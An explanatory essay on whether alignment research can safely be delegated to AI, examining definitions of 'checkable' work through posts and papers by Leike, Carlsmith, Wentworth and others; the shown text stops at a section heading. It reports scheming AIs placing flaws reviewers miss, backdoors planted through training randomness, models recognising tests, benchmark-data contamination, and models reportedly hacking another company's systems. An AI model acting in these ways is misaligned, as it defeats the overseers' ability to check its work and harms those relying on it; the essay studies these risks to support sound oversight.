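# Checkability as a condition for delegating alignment research to AI: definitions and where they fail

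## Why arguments for delegation rest on checking the work

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, even as the systems grow more capable. Since 2022, several alignment researchers have proposed that AI systems should do much of this research. Although their plans differ in detail, these researchers tend to give the same assurance that people will be able to check the work before anyone relies on it. How strong this assurance is depends on what "checkable" means, and writers on the subject use the word in several senses.

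Delegation here means letting an AI do a research task whose result people will rely on. The overseer is the person or group who must decide whether to accept and rely on the AI's work.

### The work, and why laboratories want to automate it

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new training method makes a language model less deceptive. Someone has to write code that trains the model, puts test questions to the old and new versions, and counts the false answers. Someone then has to interpret the result. If the count drops by half, the model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise the test and behave well during it. Models do recognise tests. In *Alignment is not solved*, a post looking back on 2025, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reports that the company found and removed a dataset that had made its model Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being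 evaluated. Finally, someone has to judge whether the model is safe to release by weighing this experiment with many others and estimating how the model will behave in situations too dangerous to try out.

Human researchers who can do these things are few and slow. Leike told the interviewer Daniel Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that AI labour scales much better because getting more of it only requires buying more processors. He wanted 99 or 99.9% of the tasks automated, which would multiply research output by a hundred or a thousand if the remaining human share were the only bottleneck. AI labour is also cheaper. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, put the cost of running one AI researcher at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

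Another worry is timing. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that if AI greatly speeds up the building of more capable AI while safety work still depends on human labour, the humans will probably run out of time unless developers hold back. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives a similar reason for the company's own experiments, which is that safety research has to keep pace.

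Many of these plans aim to build an alignment MVP. Leike proposed the idea in 2022, borrowing the business term "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that is already useful. People would only need to build a system capable and safe enough to help them work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Carlsmith defines an alignment MVP more exactly as AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He argues that this cannot be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence would itself meet the standard. It might not be much easier, though. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, lists among its limitations that the least capable models able to help may already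 be too dangerous if they are not properly aligned.

An alignment MVP is compatible with humans still checking its work. In an April 2025 talk at Anthropic (*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*), Carlsmith compared having one to having digital copies of one's favourite alignment researchers, and added that one might still want to look over their work.

Part of the automation has already happened. By Leike's account, over the course of 2025 Claude came to write almost all of the research code on his side of Anthropic and to read most of the model transcripts. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that a person gives a general instruction and supervises, and the AI does most of the task itself. The figure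 covers both capability and safety work, so it is weak evidence about alignment research in particular. It is also uncertain. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that no standard method exists for such measurements and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

### The argument in three premises

Filan pointed out to Leike that an AI that can do good alignment research has to be smart, creative, able to plan, and well informed about how AI systems go wrong. He asked what would be left for such a system to solve if people must first make it trustworthy.

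Checking the work offers a way out of the circle. An overseer who can tell good work from bad does not need to decide beforehand whether the producer is trustworthy, just as a teacher can mark a proof by a student known to cheat. Most of the plans rely on the following argument, though no single author states it in quite this form.

1. An overseer may give a task to an AI whose trustworthiness nobody has established, provided the overseer can detect and reject bad work before relying on it.
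2. Enough alignment research is checkable in that sense.
3. People can reach the rest of alignment research with help from the checkable part.

If all three hold, people can delegate alignment research before they know how to make the AI that does it trustworthy.

The hardest case for premise 1 is a scheming AI, which *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) defines as one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Carlsmith thinks the prospect of getting research from such an AI should scare us and that we should first look for another plan. He still keeps it as an option if overseers can do three things. They must be able to check robustly that the work is good and free of sabotage. They must also be able to get the AI to do its best, because rejecting poor work isn't enough to extract good work that the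 AI withholds. And they must prevent the AI from causing harm in other ways while it works.

That last condition limits the whole argument, because inspecting a finished result does nothing about damage done while producing it. For example, Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI recently paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Plans for delegation therefore need containment as well as checking, but the three premises concern only checking.

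Premise 2 depends on what "enough" means. In its 2022 post, OpenAI supports the premise with a general belief that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, and expects human researchers to spend more and more of their effort on review. Chen and colleagues take a narrower approach and pick tasks for which a check already exists. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery of the user. The agents proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and sent the result to a separate evaluator that scored it on public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues call this work "comparatively safe to automate" because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human's judgment, determines whether a fix works.

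The argument needs premise 3 because some alignment research has no benchmark. Carlsmith's version starts with research that experiments or formal methods can test. Automated researchers could do a vast amount of it, and some of that work would improve how everything else is checked, through trials of ways to use AI assistance in review, studies of what goes on inside models, and better detection of scheming. In his talk he called this a "one-two punch". Bowkis and colleagues doubt that it would work. They argue that even agents with no hidden objective could leave people with a compelling and badly wrong estimate of whether the next model is safe, because human reviewers systematically err on some of the judgements that go into the estimate.

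Premise 3 also has a fallback. In a later post, Leike grants that the parts of research that depend on taste may be hard to automate, but argues that researchers would still get far more done if AI did all the engineering. This claim is more modest because it leaves the hardest judgements to people.

### What a definition has to get right

For the argument to be valid, "checkable" has to mean the same thing in premise 1 and premise 2. Premise 1 is easiest to believe under a strict definition, such as that a competent overseer would catch nearly every serious flaw, including deliberate ones, while premise 2 is easiest to believe under a loose one, such as that experts can usually form a view. A writer who switches between the two definitions can make both premises look true without showing that any one kind of work satisfies both.

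A definition of checkability should separate safe delegation from unsafe delegation. One way it can fail is by approving delegation that is unsafe. For example, a rule might let an AI write experiment code whenever the code runs without error. The AI could then submit a program that trains the model on the test questions. The program would run and the model would score very well, but only because it had learned the answers. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by having a monitor check each method's code for any use of benchmark data before training began.

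A definition can also fail by ruling out safe delegation, such as some brainstorming. One task Leike described to Filan was to give an AI a finished paper and ask for next steps or new experiments. Nobody can reliably tell whether such an idea is good when they first see it, so a definition that required overseers to judge the quality of work on receipt would rule the task out. But people run the experiment before they rely on the idea, so a bad idea wastes some time and computing power. Leike's later post builds on this by proposing to let the models try many things, filter the findings, and have the models replicate the most interesting ones many times.

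A single suggestion is safe in this way if the team tests it before using it, but this is less clear for a year of suggestions that determine which questions the team asks. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the tasks that people supervise badly.

A definition of checkability can be dangerous whether it is too loose or too strict. If it clears too much work for delegation, it could lead to the release of a dangerous model. If it bars too much, the work stays with the scarce human researchers whose slowness was the reason for delegating. If capability research does not wait for them, the same dangerous model may arrive after less safety work has been done.

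### Five things a definition must fix

Whether experiment code is checkable depends on the code, the reviewer, the budget and the purpose, so the claim that it is checkable can change from true to false when any of these changes. A full definition of checkability has to specify five things.

1. Who checks. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average online workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even with the task broken into small parts. In alignment the choice of expert matters too, because experts disagree about which existing research is good.
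2. With what time and money. Bowkis and colleagues expect the sheer volume of AI-generated research to press reviewers into haste. Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents gives a sense of scale, though it looks for misbehaviour and not for research errors: according to Mint, one system there flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 go to humans.
3. Before which decision. A check good enough for choosing tomorrow's experiment may be far too weak for releasing a model. A team can drop a failed experiment, whereas a misaligned model may do catastrophic harm before anyone finds the error in the assessment that cleared it.
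4. Against which producer. A careless AI makes errors anywhere. An AI trained to win reviewers' approval will tend to leave the errors that reviewers miss, and a scheming AI may place them there on purpose. Carlsmith points out that the good record of physics or biology in evaluating research offers less comfort against sabotage, since those fields have seldom had to withstand it.
5. With what tolerated rate of false acceptance. False acceptance is the case in which the overseer accepts work that is in fact flawed. No realistic check brings it to zero, so a definition has to say how much is too much.

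The rate in the fifth item can refer to two different numbers. Suppose an AI delivers 1,000 results, of which 100 are flawed, and reviewers accept all the sound ones and catch 95 of the flawed ones. Then 5% of the flawed results get through, but only about 0.6% of the 905 accepted results are flawed. The second rate may be low enough for most purposes, but not if one of the five flawed results is the reason for releasing an unsafe model.

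Once all five matters are settled, a claim of checkability can be tested. For example, the claim might be that two engineers with a day each can decide, before an expensive training run, whether a program from a careless but not scheming AI is correct, and will miss no more than one flawed program in twenty.

### Measurable, reproducible, understandable

Measurability is one of three ideas that are easy to confuse with checkability. Work is measurable when it yields a number. Anthropic's main measure of how well its models behave comes from automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges the transcript. Leike reports that Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, did much better on this measure than Opus 4 had in May. He calls it the best metric available but very imperfect. Anyone can see that the score improved, but an overseer still has to judge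 how far the improvement shows that the newer model is safer.

Work is reproducible when repeating it gives the same result. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being examined that it is being tested. Another team could run the same files and get the same reassuring result every time, because the file name would still reveal the test.

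Work is understandable when a person can follow what was done and why. Chen and colleagues made their agents write a short paper on each method before training, so that people could follow thousands of lines of machine-written research without rerunning it. Because a clear description can be false, a second monitor then compared each paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially. Even an accurate paper only describes what the AI tried. It doesn't show whether the method makes a model less deceptive, which Chen and colleagues tested separately with benchmarks.

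## Checkable as easier to check than to produce

People usually support premise 2, that enough alignment research is checkable, by arguing that research is easier to check than to produce. On this definition, a task is checkable if judging a proposed answer takes less work than finding one. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes many trials to solve but is easy to check once finished. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a more extreme example. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and publishes only the product, recovering the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

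In both cases, a person can safely accept a stranger's answer. Advocates of delegation hope the same holds for research by an AI that nobody yet trusts.

### Certificates

The precise version of the idea comes from complexity theory, which studies how the work of answering a question grows with the question's size. One of its main classes, NP, consists of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Complexity theorists call the proof a certificate and the checking procedure a verifier. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The verifier has to meet two conditions:

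- If the true answer is yes, at least one short certificate makes the verifier accept.
- If the true answer is no, no certificate makes it accept.

A standard example is the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to exactly a given target. For the list 14, 23, 31, 45, 58, 67 and the target 99, the answer is yes. The certificate is the selection 23, 31, 45, and adding those numbers confirms the answer.

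If the target is changed to 100, the answer is no, and there is no selection to show as proof. The obvious way to confirm the answer is to check every selection. A list of n numbers has 2ⁿ selections, counting the empty one, so six numbers have 64. With sixty numbers, a computer that tests a billion selections per second would need about 36 years. Better methods are much faster, but when the numbers have many digits, all known methods still take time that grows exponentially with the length of the list. Nobody has found a kind of short certificate that works for every "no" answer.

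Because of the second condition, the producer's honesty doesn't matter here. A liar who wants the verifier to accept the target 100 can submit any selection, but none will add up to 100.

### Confirming a flaw and ruling flaws out

A flaw in research works much like a certificate, in that it is easier to check than to find. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) imagines a language model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a program that large, but confirming a bug is much easier if someone names an input and the line where the program then goes wrong.

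"This program has a bug" therefore resembles a "yes" in subset sum, while "this program has no bugs" resembles a "no", because a reviewer who has found nothing after a day has ruled out only what they examined. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, started a long online discussion of this subject. One commenter there argued that seeing a plan doesn't make it easy to verify that it contains no hidden message. The commenter called this question "more co-NPish than NP-ish", co-NP being the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates.

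Wei's other example shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of claim. Wei observes that building the software behind a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but anyone can quickly verify that the site works. A visitor can confirm that the pages load and the photographs appear, but can learn almost nothing from the visit about whether the site leaks passwords.

An overseer needs only one confirmed flaw to reject a piece of work, but accepting it requires some confidence that no serious flaw remains. Another commenter under Wentworth's post asked how AI help could give people that confidence. If an AI repeatedly points out problems for people to fix, the work improves, but people still have no reason to believe the AI when it finally reports that everything is fine. Debate is one attempt to give them a reason, because a rival AI has an incentive to expose any remaining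 flaws.

### The evidence from ordinary research

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022) argues, mostly from examples, that alignment research, too, is easier to check than to produce. He points out that spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and that shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Companies also spend far less time judging employees than the employees spend working. If these judgments didn't work at all, he argues, promotions and firings would be essentially random.

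He also gives the example of nutritional supplements, which often lack the ingredients or benefits their makers claim. Buyers can't tell without laboratory equipment, so low-quality products flood the market.

Leike's most relevant evidence is an experiment in which NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had separate committees review the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. The committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and he puts their agreement on accepting the top-rated papers at 94%.

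These numbers show that reviewers detect something real, but much of the 77% agreement could arise by chance. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery would still agree on 62.5% of them, mostly because both would reject the same papers. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since two committees can miss the same error. Leike thinks the principle holds at least for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, but he leaves open whether such papers advance human knowledge.

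Leike doesn't claim that any of this proves alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. But he argues that if it weren't, a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to find the solution again. In his talk, he called this prospect "kind of rough and also weird". The prospect is bad news, but that isn't evidence against it. People can also accept each other's ideas based on the proposer's record and apparent motives, but an overseer has much less of that to go on with an AI of unknown trustworthiness.

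Leike names exceptions to the principle as well. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a given string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Two of his caveats bear directly on delegation:

- An AI that controls only the randomness used in training can plant a backdoor in a model, meaning a hidden behaviour that a chosen signal sets off. A reviewer who has never heard of this attack would miss it in the training code.
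- If reviewers fear that code may be malicious, they can't run it to see what it does. Rewriting it from scratch may then be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

Both caveats concern a producer that may be working against the overseer. The argument for delegation relies on checking so that people can accept work from such a producer. Leike's examples come mostly from settings where the producer is at worst careless or self-interested, so they provide the least support for the principle in the adversarial case, which matters most for delegation.

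Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, states the principle more strongly in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He writes that in practical research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He presents this as a lesson of experience, in a list of disagreements that he says he mostly states without argument. He also says it isn't part of his central plan for alignment.

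### The question nobody asked

Wentworth thinks people are wrong to conclude from complexity theory that checking is generally easier than producing. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are much harder to solve than to check, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture supports that conclusion only for those problems.

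His counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

One commenter replied that an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program, because it can reject one whose behaviour is unclear and ask for one that obviously stops. Another objected that verification in complexity theory means checking a proof, and the producer in Wentworth's example hadn't offered one. A third argued mathematically that checking never has to be harder than producing, because for any fixed yes-or-no question, a verifier can ignore the certificate and work out the answer by the producer's own method.

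These replies answer the example of the program that stops, because an overseer who may refuse unclear work doesn't need a test that works in every case. But refusing unclear work doesn't protect the overseer from work that looks obviously sound but is not.

The commenter who had proposed sending programs back expected that someone could always point out the trick to the overseer, who would then see it too. As evidence, the commenter cited a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone had shown them where to look. The opposing commenter answered that people would not notice the cases that fooled them, so the lack of known examples proves little. The first replied that in software, anyone who claims to have found a weakness can prove it by carrying out the attack. That is a good answer for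 software, but with a theoretical argument about how a future model will behave, there is nothing to attack yet.

Another objection applies even if the AI deceives no one. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, a post from 2020, Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. He builds it, finds that it works as promised, and shares the plans online. But he never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb, and the model would have answered yes if he had. Anyone can now use the plans, which can't be withdrawn, to build a nuclear weapon at home.

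In this story, checking was far easier than producing. Wentworth could not have designed the generator, but he could see that it produced power. The check failed because it tested for the wrong thing, so making it easier or more careful would not have helped.

One commenter objected that this is a story about dangerous technology in too many hands, and that the danger would remain even if developers solved alignment completely. That is a fair description of the bomb, but the same thing could happen in alignment research. A team might ask for a training method that reduces deception on a set of tests, and get one, without asking how the trained model behaves when it has a chance to disable its monitoring.

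Another commenter thought the point that no tool is perfectly safe was too obvious to mention. Wentworth answered that a safeguard in the design has to work only once, whereas a system that depends on its users to ask the right questions gives them a new chance to fail with every use. He compared the safeguard to a table saw that stops automatically when the blade touches skin. The commenter thought this claim was too strong. They suspected that accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned how accidents happen, and that the rates can keep falling.

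Wentworth later extended the argument to ordinary shopping. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, from 2024, he predicts that research into almost anything in his house would turn up defects he would have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't know what to look for, manufacturers have little reason to fix such defects. He expects delegated alignment work to be flawed in the same way. He puts the chance that Christiano is right about the ease of verification near zero, but still thinks people have a real chance of successfully delegating most alignment work.

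A commenter reported the opposite experience with popular products: on closer study, most turned out to contain clever ideas the commenter had missed. Anecdotes like these can't settle how common hidden defects are. In another exchange under the same post, a commenter complained that Wentworth was attacking the claim that verification is easy, when the original claim was only that it is easier than generation. Wentworth denied claiming that all or most important properties are hard to verify. He argued that a single hard-to-verify property is enough if people's survival depends on it.

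If Wentworth is right about this, evidence that checking is easier than producing on average isn't enough to defend the comparative definition. Reviewers might judge 99 properties of a new training method easily and accurately, and still have no good reason to rely on it if they can't judge the hundredth.

### Whether a powerful output can be humanly checkable

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that no AI output is both "humanly checkable" and powerful enough to save the world from other, unaligned AIs. He calls a use of advanced AI that would save the world in this way a "pivotal act".

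He argues that because people can't carry out such an act now, an AI that makes it possible must have worked out something about the world that they don't know, at least that a certain sequence of actions leads to the desired result. Without that knowledge, people can't work out everything the actions will do. He compares them to people in the thirteenth century looking at a correct design for an air conditioner. They would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics they don't know.

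Yudkowsky's argument is strong if the overseer must know all the effects of an output, but it doesn't rule out checking one stated property. In subset sum, someone who has never seen the selection 23, 31, 45 can still confirm it by adding the numbers. People in the thirteenth century who managed to build the air conditioner could feel that the air was cold, but they could not have predicted that some refrigerants damage the ozone layer.

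Christiano calls the claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He also rejects the idea that safety depends on a pivotal act. He thinks aligned AI systems can reduce the risk through many contributions, including better alignment research, and that no single one has to be decisive. This helps the case for checking, because a single research result usually involves a much narrower claim than a plan for a pivotal act does.

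It doesn't remove the difficulty, however. Developers will use the results to build the next generation of AI systems. Leike says this gives AI systems a path to try to gain power over people, so automated alignment research needs especially close scrutiny. Someone must eventually judge what effects the research will have when developers act on it.

### Work the overseer could have done

A related definition, based on the overseer's ability rather than the effort required, counts work as checkable if the overseer could have done it. Leike relies on something close to this in *Alignment is not solved*. He expects people to be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher is doing, because alignment research is their own area of expertise. He doesn't extend this to more capable systems. Once people no longer understand what models do on many tasks, he writes, working with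 current methods would be like trying to raise the score on a test whose contents nobody can inspect and which people only partly trust.

This definition has some theoretical support, since an overseer who knows the producer's method can always check the work by repeating it. But repeating all the work would defeat the purpose of delegating it, so Leike's claim has to be that reading the work is enough to check it.

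Checking someone else's work can be harder than doing one's own. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post explained that people who produce something can stick to the parts of a subject they understand well, whereas people who verify it must deal with whatever the author chose to do. For example, an engineer may write good training code using familiar libraries and simple methods, yet miss a backdoor hidden in someone else's random number settings. Yudkowsky similarly argues that nobody could guarantee they would foresee all the effects of a plan made by an unaligned human who was as intelligent as they were and was trying to fool them.

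The definition can allow unsafe delegation when the producer is deceptive, and it can also rule out safe delegation. Any overseer with a computer can check the factors of Cook's number, even though none could have found them.

The phrase "human-level" also covers systems with very uneven abilities. In his 2022 essay, Leike wrote that an automated alignment researcher would have to exceed people in only a few domains and could be worse than them in most others. Such a system might be human-level overall, but in the domains where it was better, the overseer could not have done the work, so the reason for expecting people to understand that work would no longer apply.

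### Why a cost gap is not enough

By Leike's own figures, work can be much easier to check than to produce and still take more time to check than a team has. Suppose ten researchers use AI to multiply their output a hundredfold, so that it equals the work of 1,000 people. At 12 hours of review for every 1,000 hours of writing, they need 12 full-time reviewers, which is more than the whole team. If their output grows a thousandfold, they need 120, even though checking still takes only 1.2% as long as writing. Leike hopes that AI will also take over much of the reviewing, but then the overseer needs a reason to trust the AI reviewers.

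The comparison also leaves out how accurate the check is. An overseer can approve everything unread with almost no effort, so if that counted as checking, nearly every task would be checkable. To exclude this, the definition has to include a tolerated rate of false acceptance, and the effort needed to check depends heavily on that rate.

In the discussion under Wentworth's post, one commenter argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Another replied that if an error in a paper carried a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write one either. Both are probably right. Reviewing and writing both take more work as the tolerance for error falls, but not necessarily at the same rate. The 12 hours in Leike's example are enough to reach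 the accuracy a conference needs, and a conference can publish some bad papers without serious harm.

The second participant also argued that delegation requires only a "meaningful probability" of catching fraud. That may be enough for routine experiments, but not for a decision to release a powerful model.

The second condition for NP rules out false acceptance, even when the proof comes from a liar, so the accuracy of the check is never in question. Human review of research has no such guarantee. Writers who cite P ≠ NP in support of delegation apply the difference in effort between producing and checking to research, without the guarantee that makes the easier check trustworthy.

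The definition can also be too strict. Suppose an AI spends two hours on a calculation, and the only reliable check is for a person to spend two hours doing it independently. Checking takes as long as producing the answer, so the task is not checkable under the comparative definition. But delegating it is safe if the person does the check before anyone uses the result, and two matching answers are better evidence than one. The comparison measures how much labour delegation saves rather than whether it is safe.

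The difference in effort between producing research and checking it is still useful to know when an overseer already has a reliable check, because it indicates how much research the available reviewers can handle. Reports of specific flaws are the best case. An overseer can accept a demonstrated bug or counterexample from a completely untrusted AI, because they can check the demonstration without trusting the AI.

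Overseers can also require the producer to supply evidence and refuse work that comes without it. Leike imagines an AI that writes code that relies on its "intuition" that a certain number is prime. If the AI can't give evidence, people have to throw the code away, even though it may well be correct. He thinks alignment research can tolerate such losses better than a commercial product can, since an automated researcher doesn't have to compete in a market.

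Such a rule works only if people can say what would count as evidence. In the discussion under his 2024 post, Wentworth gave the example of choosing a refrigerator. He could not write down an exact test of whether a given model was the best one for him by his own long-term values, so he could not verify a supposed proof that it was. A commenter replied that this does not count as a problem in the complexity-theory sense, hard or otherwise. People know a slow procedure that would settle a hard subset-sum question, but the commenter could not describe any procedure, however slow, that would settle the refrigerator question.

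## Checkable as having clear criteria on which experts agree

Wentworth could not check the choice of a refrigerator because he could not say exactly what would make an answer correct. Another definition starts from this problem and counts a task as checkable if it has a clear standard of success and experts who apply that standard reach the same verdict, however long the checking takes.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

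Jan Leike's 2024 essay *Crisp and fuzzy tasks* introduced the usual terms for this distinction. Bowkis and colleagues follow him in placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have clear criteria, people can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues give the examples of proving a mathematical result and writing code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks, such as their examples of identifying the objects in an image and deciding what a research paper implies, are ones where it is harder to specify what makes an output good and reasonable experts may disagree.

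If only crisp tasks were safe to delegate, premise 2, that enough alignment research is checkable, would be doubtful. Leike himself wrote on X that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. Bowkis and colleagues explain why alignment has more fuzzy tasks than capability research does. Capability researchers can train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and try again, but alignment researchers need to know whether a model will do harm once deployed, and can't safely deploy it to find out. They therefore study proxies, measurable things that stand in for the property they care about, such as scores on honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models. They then have to judge, without a formula, how much the proxy reveals about that property.

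The word "fuzzy" covers at least two problems. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a 2026 post about testing AI on everyday software tasks, separates tasks with unclear goals from tasks with clear goals whose achievement is hard to check. "Give this model a better personality" has an unclear goal, whereas "Find out whether this model would disable its monitoring if it had the chance" has a clear one, but a team may have no good way to tell whether the answer it gets is right. An overseer can often clarify a goal by talking to the people who want the work and writing down what they mean. Rewording the question about monitoring would not help, because the overseer lacks the evidence to check the answer.

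Another post, *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, divides tasks more finely, and compares sorting them into "easy to verify" and "hard to verify" to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader who liked the post's list thought it most important to set aside tasks that are merely expensive to verify, and expected AI to automate those much sooner than the others. Such tasks may still be crisp, since a month-long training run can have a result that nobody disputes.

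### Easy and hard to supervise

Besides separating crisp tasks from fuzzy ones, Bowkis and colleagues distinguish tasks by how well people can judge the output. They don't claim that people should delegate crisp tasks and keep fuzzy ones. Spotting buses in pictures is fuzzy because nobody can write down exact rules for when a picture contains a bus, but it is easy to supervise because almost anyone can see whether there is one. A task is hard to supervise if people's judgements of whether its output is correct are systematically flawed.

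The word "systematically" matters because extra reviewers can correct random mistakes. If each of five reviewers independently overlooks a certain flaw 30% of the time, all five will overlook it only about 0.2% of the time. But if they share a mistaken belief that hides the flaw, all five will overlook it every time, and adding a sixth reviewer with the same belief won't help.

Bowkis and colleagues apply this distinction only to fuzzy tasks. Applying it to crisp ones as well gives four cases:

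| | Easy to supervise | Hard to supervise |
|---|---|---|
| **Crisp** | Writing a program for a competition that tests every entry automatically | Deciding whether training code plants a backdoor in a model |
| **Fuzzy** | Spotting a bus in a picture | Judging what an experiment implies for a future model |

The backdoor is the kind Leike described, planted through the randomness used in training. Whether the model has a backdoor is a question with a definite answer, and reviewers who had never heard of the attack would agree that the code was clean. The task isn't crisp as Bowkis and colleagues define it, because they require that people can verify success, but these reviewers would believe they had verified it. An overseer who sorts tasks by how clear the question is and whether reviewers agree would classify this one as safe to delegate.

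A rule that allowed only crisp tasks would also bar a good deal of harmless work, such as rewriting a muddled paragraph in a paper. No checklist defines good prose, and two editors may prefer different versions. But the researcher who wrote the original can compare the two paragraphs and reject the new one if it is no clearer or has changed the meaning. Bowkis and colleagues class writing as fuzzy but easy to supervise. They think models already write well because people's ratings of writing are reliable enough to train on.

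Suppose a team trains a small model to deceive its users and then finds a method that stops it. The team wants to know whether the method would also work on a much larger model that became deceptive without anyone intending it. The small model's results are some evidence, but researchers have no rule for how much weight to give them, and they have never been able to check such a guess against what happened. Bowkis and colleagues think safety assessments will depend on many such judgements.

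The distinction between easy and hard supervision is the better guide to delegation because it concerns whether people's verdicts are right, which matters much more than whether they can state the rule behind a verdict.

### What agreement among experts shows

Experts can agree on a wrong conclusion, which is a reason not to use their agreement as the test of checkability, even though it is the part of the definition that an overseer can most easily observe. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted that light waves travel through an invisible medium called the luminiferous aether. Their argument was sensible, since sound and the other waves they knew all travelled through something, but the conclusion was wrong. As Bowkis and colleagues recount, physicists abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.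 In 1880, a panel of leading physicists would probably have approved a competent paper that assumed the aether, with little dissent.

Physics recovered because experiments eventually exposed the mistake, and physicists could run them safely. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) argues that capability research has a similar safeguard, because benchmark scores eventually show whether an idea is good, even if that is hard to judge at first. In alignment, the corresponding test would be dangerous, since it would mean deploying a misaligned superintelligence and observing what happens.

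Experts in AI safety often don't agree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this in *TASTE* by having Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for safety experiments and asking experienced researchers to score them. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for the preferences that researchers held after discussion and marked as strongly confident. The rise can't simply be due to partners persuading each other, because the study compared each researcher with the two people in the other pair.

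The final benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points out of five, which leaves 92 pairs with estimated agreement of 77%. The benchmark's makers selected these pairs because people agreed on them, so the 77% is not evidence that judging proposals is fairly crisp in general.

Some of the disagreements were about whether a technique would work. Others had more ordinary causes, such as one researcher misreading the proposal. Low agreement can therefore mean that the reviewers were hurried or careless, which an overseer can address.

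Disagreement of this kind is also often harmless. If two researchers can't agree on which experiment to run first, the team can run either. A poor choice may waste substantial time or resources, as Baig and colleagues warn, but nobody ends up relying on a false result. An overseer who sees reviewers disagree at least knows that their judgement may be unreliable, but gets no such warning when they all make the same mistake.

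### Judgement calls inside crisp work

In a long comment under *Alignment is not solved*, someone who appears to be Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, argues that it is a mistake to classify whole tasks as crisp or fuzzy, as the definition has done so far. A model that writes a large new program makes dozens of fuzzy decisions, such as how to structure the code so that people can read it, what to plot, and which patterns in the data to point out. Every long task that looks crisp is full of such decisions. An overseer therefore can't separate out the fuzzy part and check only that, and checking every decision would take too much work.

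Pfau, Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI tries to provoke another model into misbehaving. The AI has to decide which kinds of misbehaviour to look for, what situations to set up, how to interpret what the model did, and how to present the results, so the job is less well defined than it sounds. Anyone who later judges the quality of the tests is relying on all of those decisions.

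In his reply to the comment, Leike said that most of these decisions arguably don't matter much, and that he expected people to keep evaluating the important results themselves, at least for a while. But he conceded that improving models at fuzzy tasks is one of the weakest points in the case for automating alignment, and that researchers had made little progress on it. In the post itself, he called automated alignment research "a hard fuzzy task" and said that decisions based on taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's research time.

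### Two research questions given to AI agents

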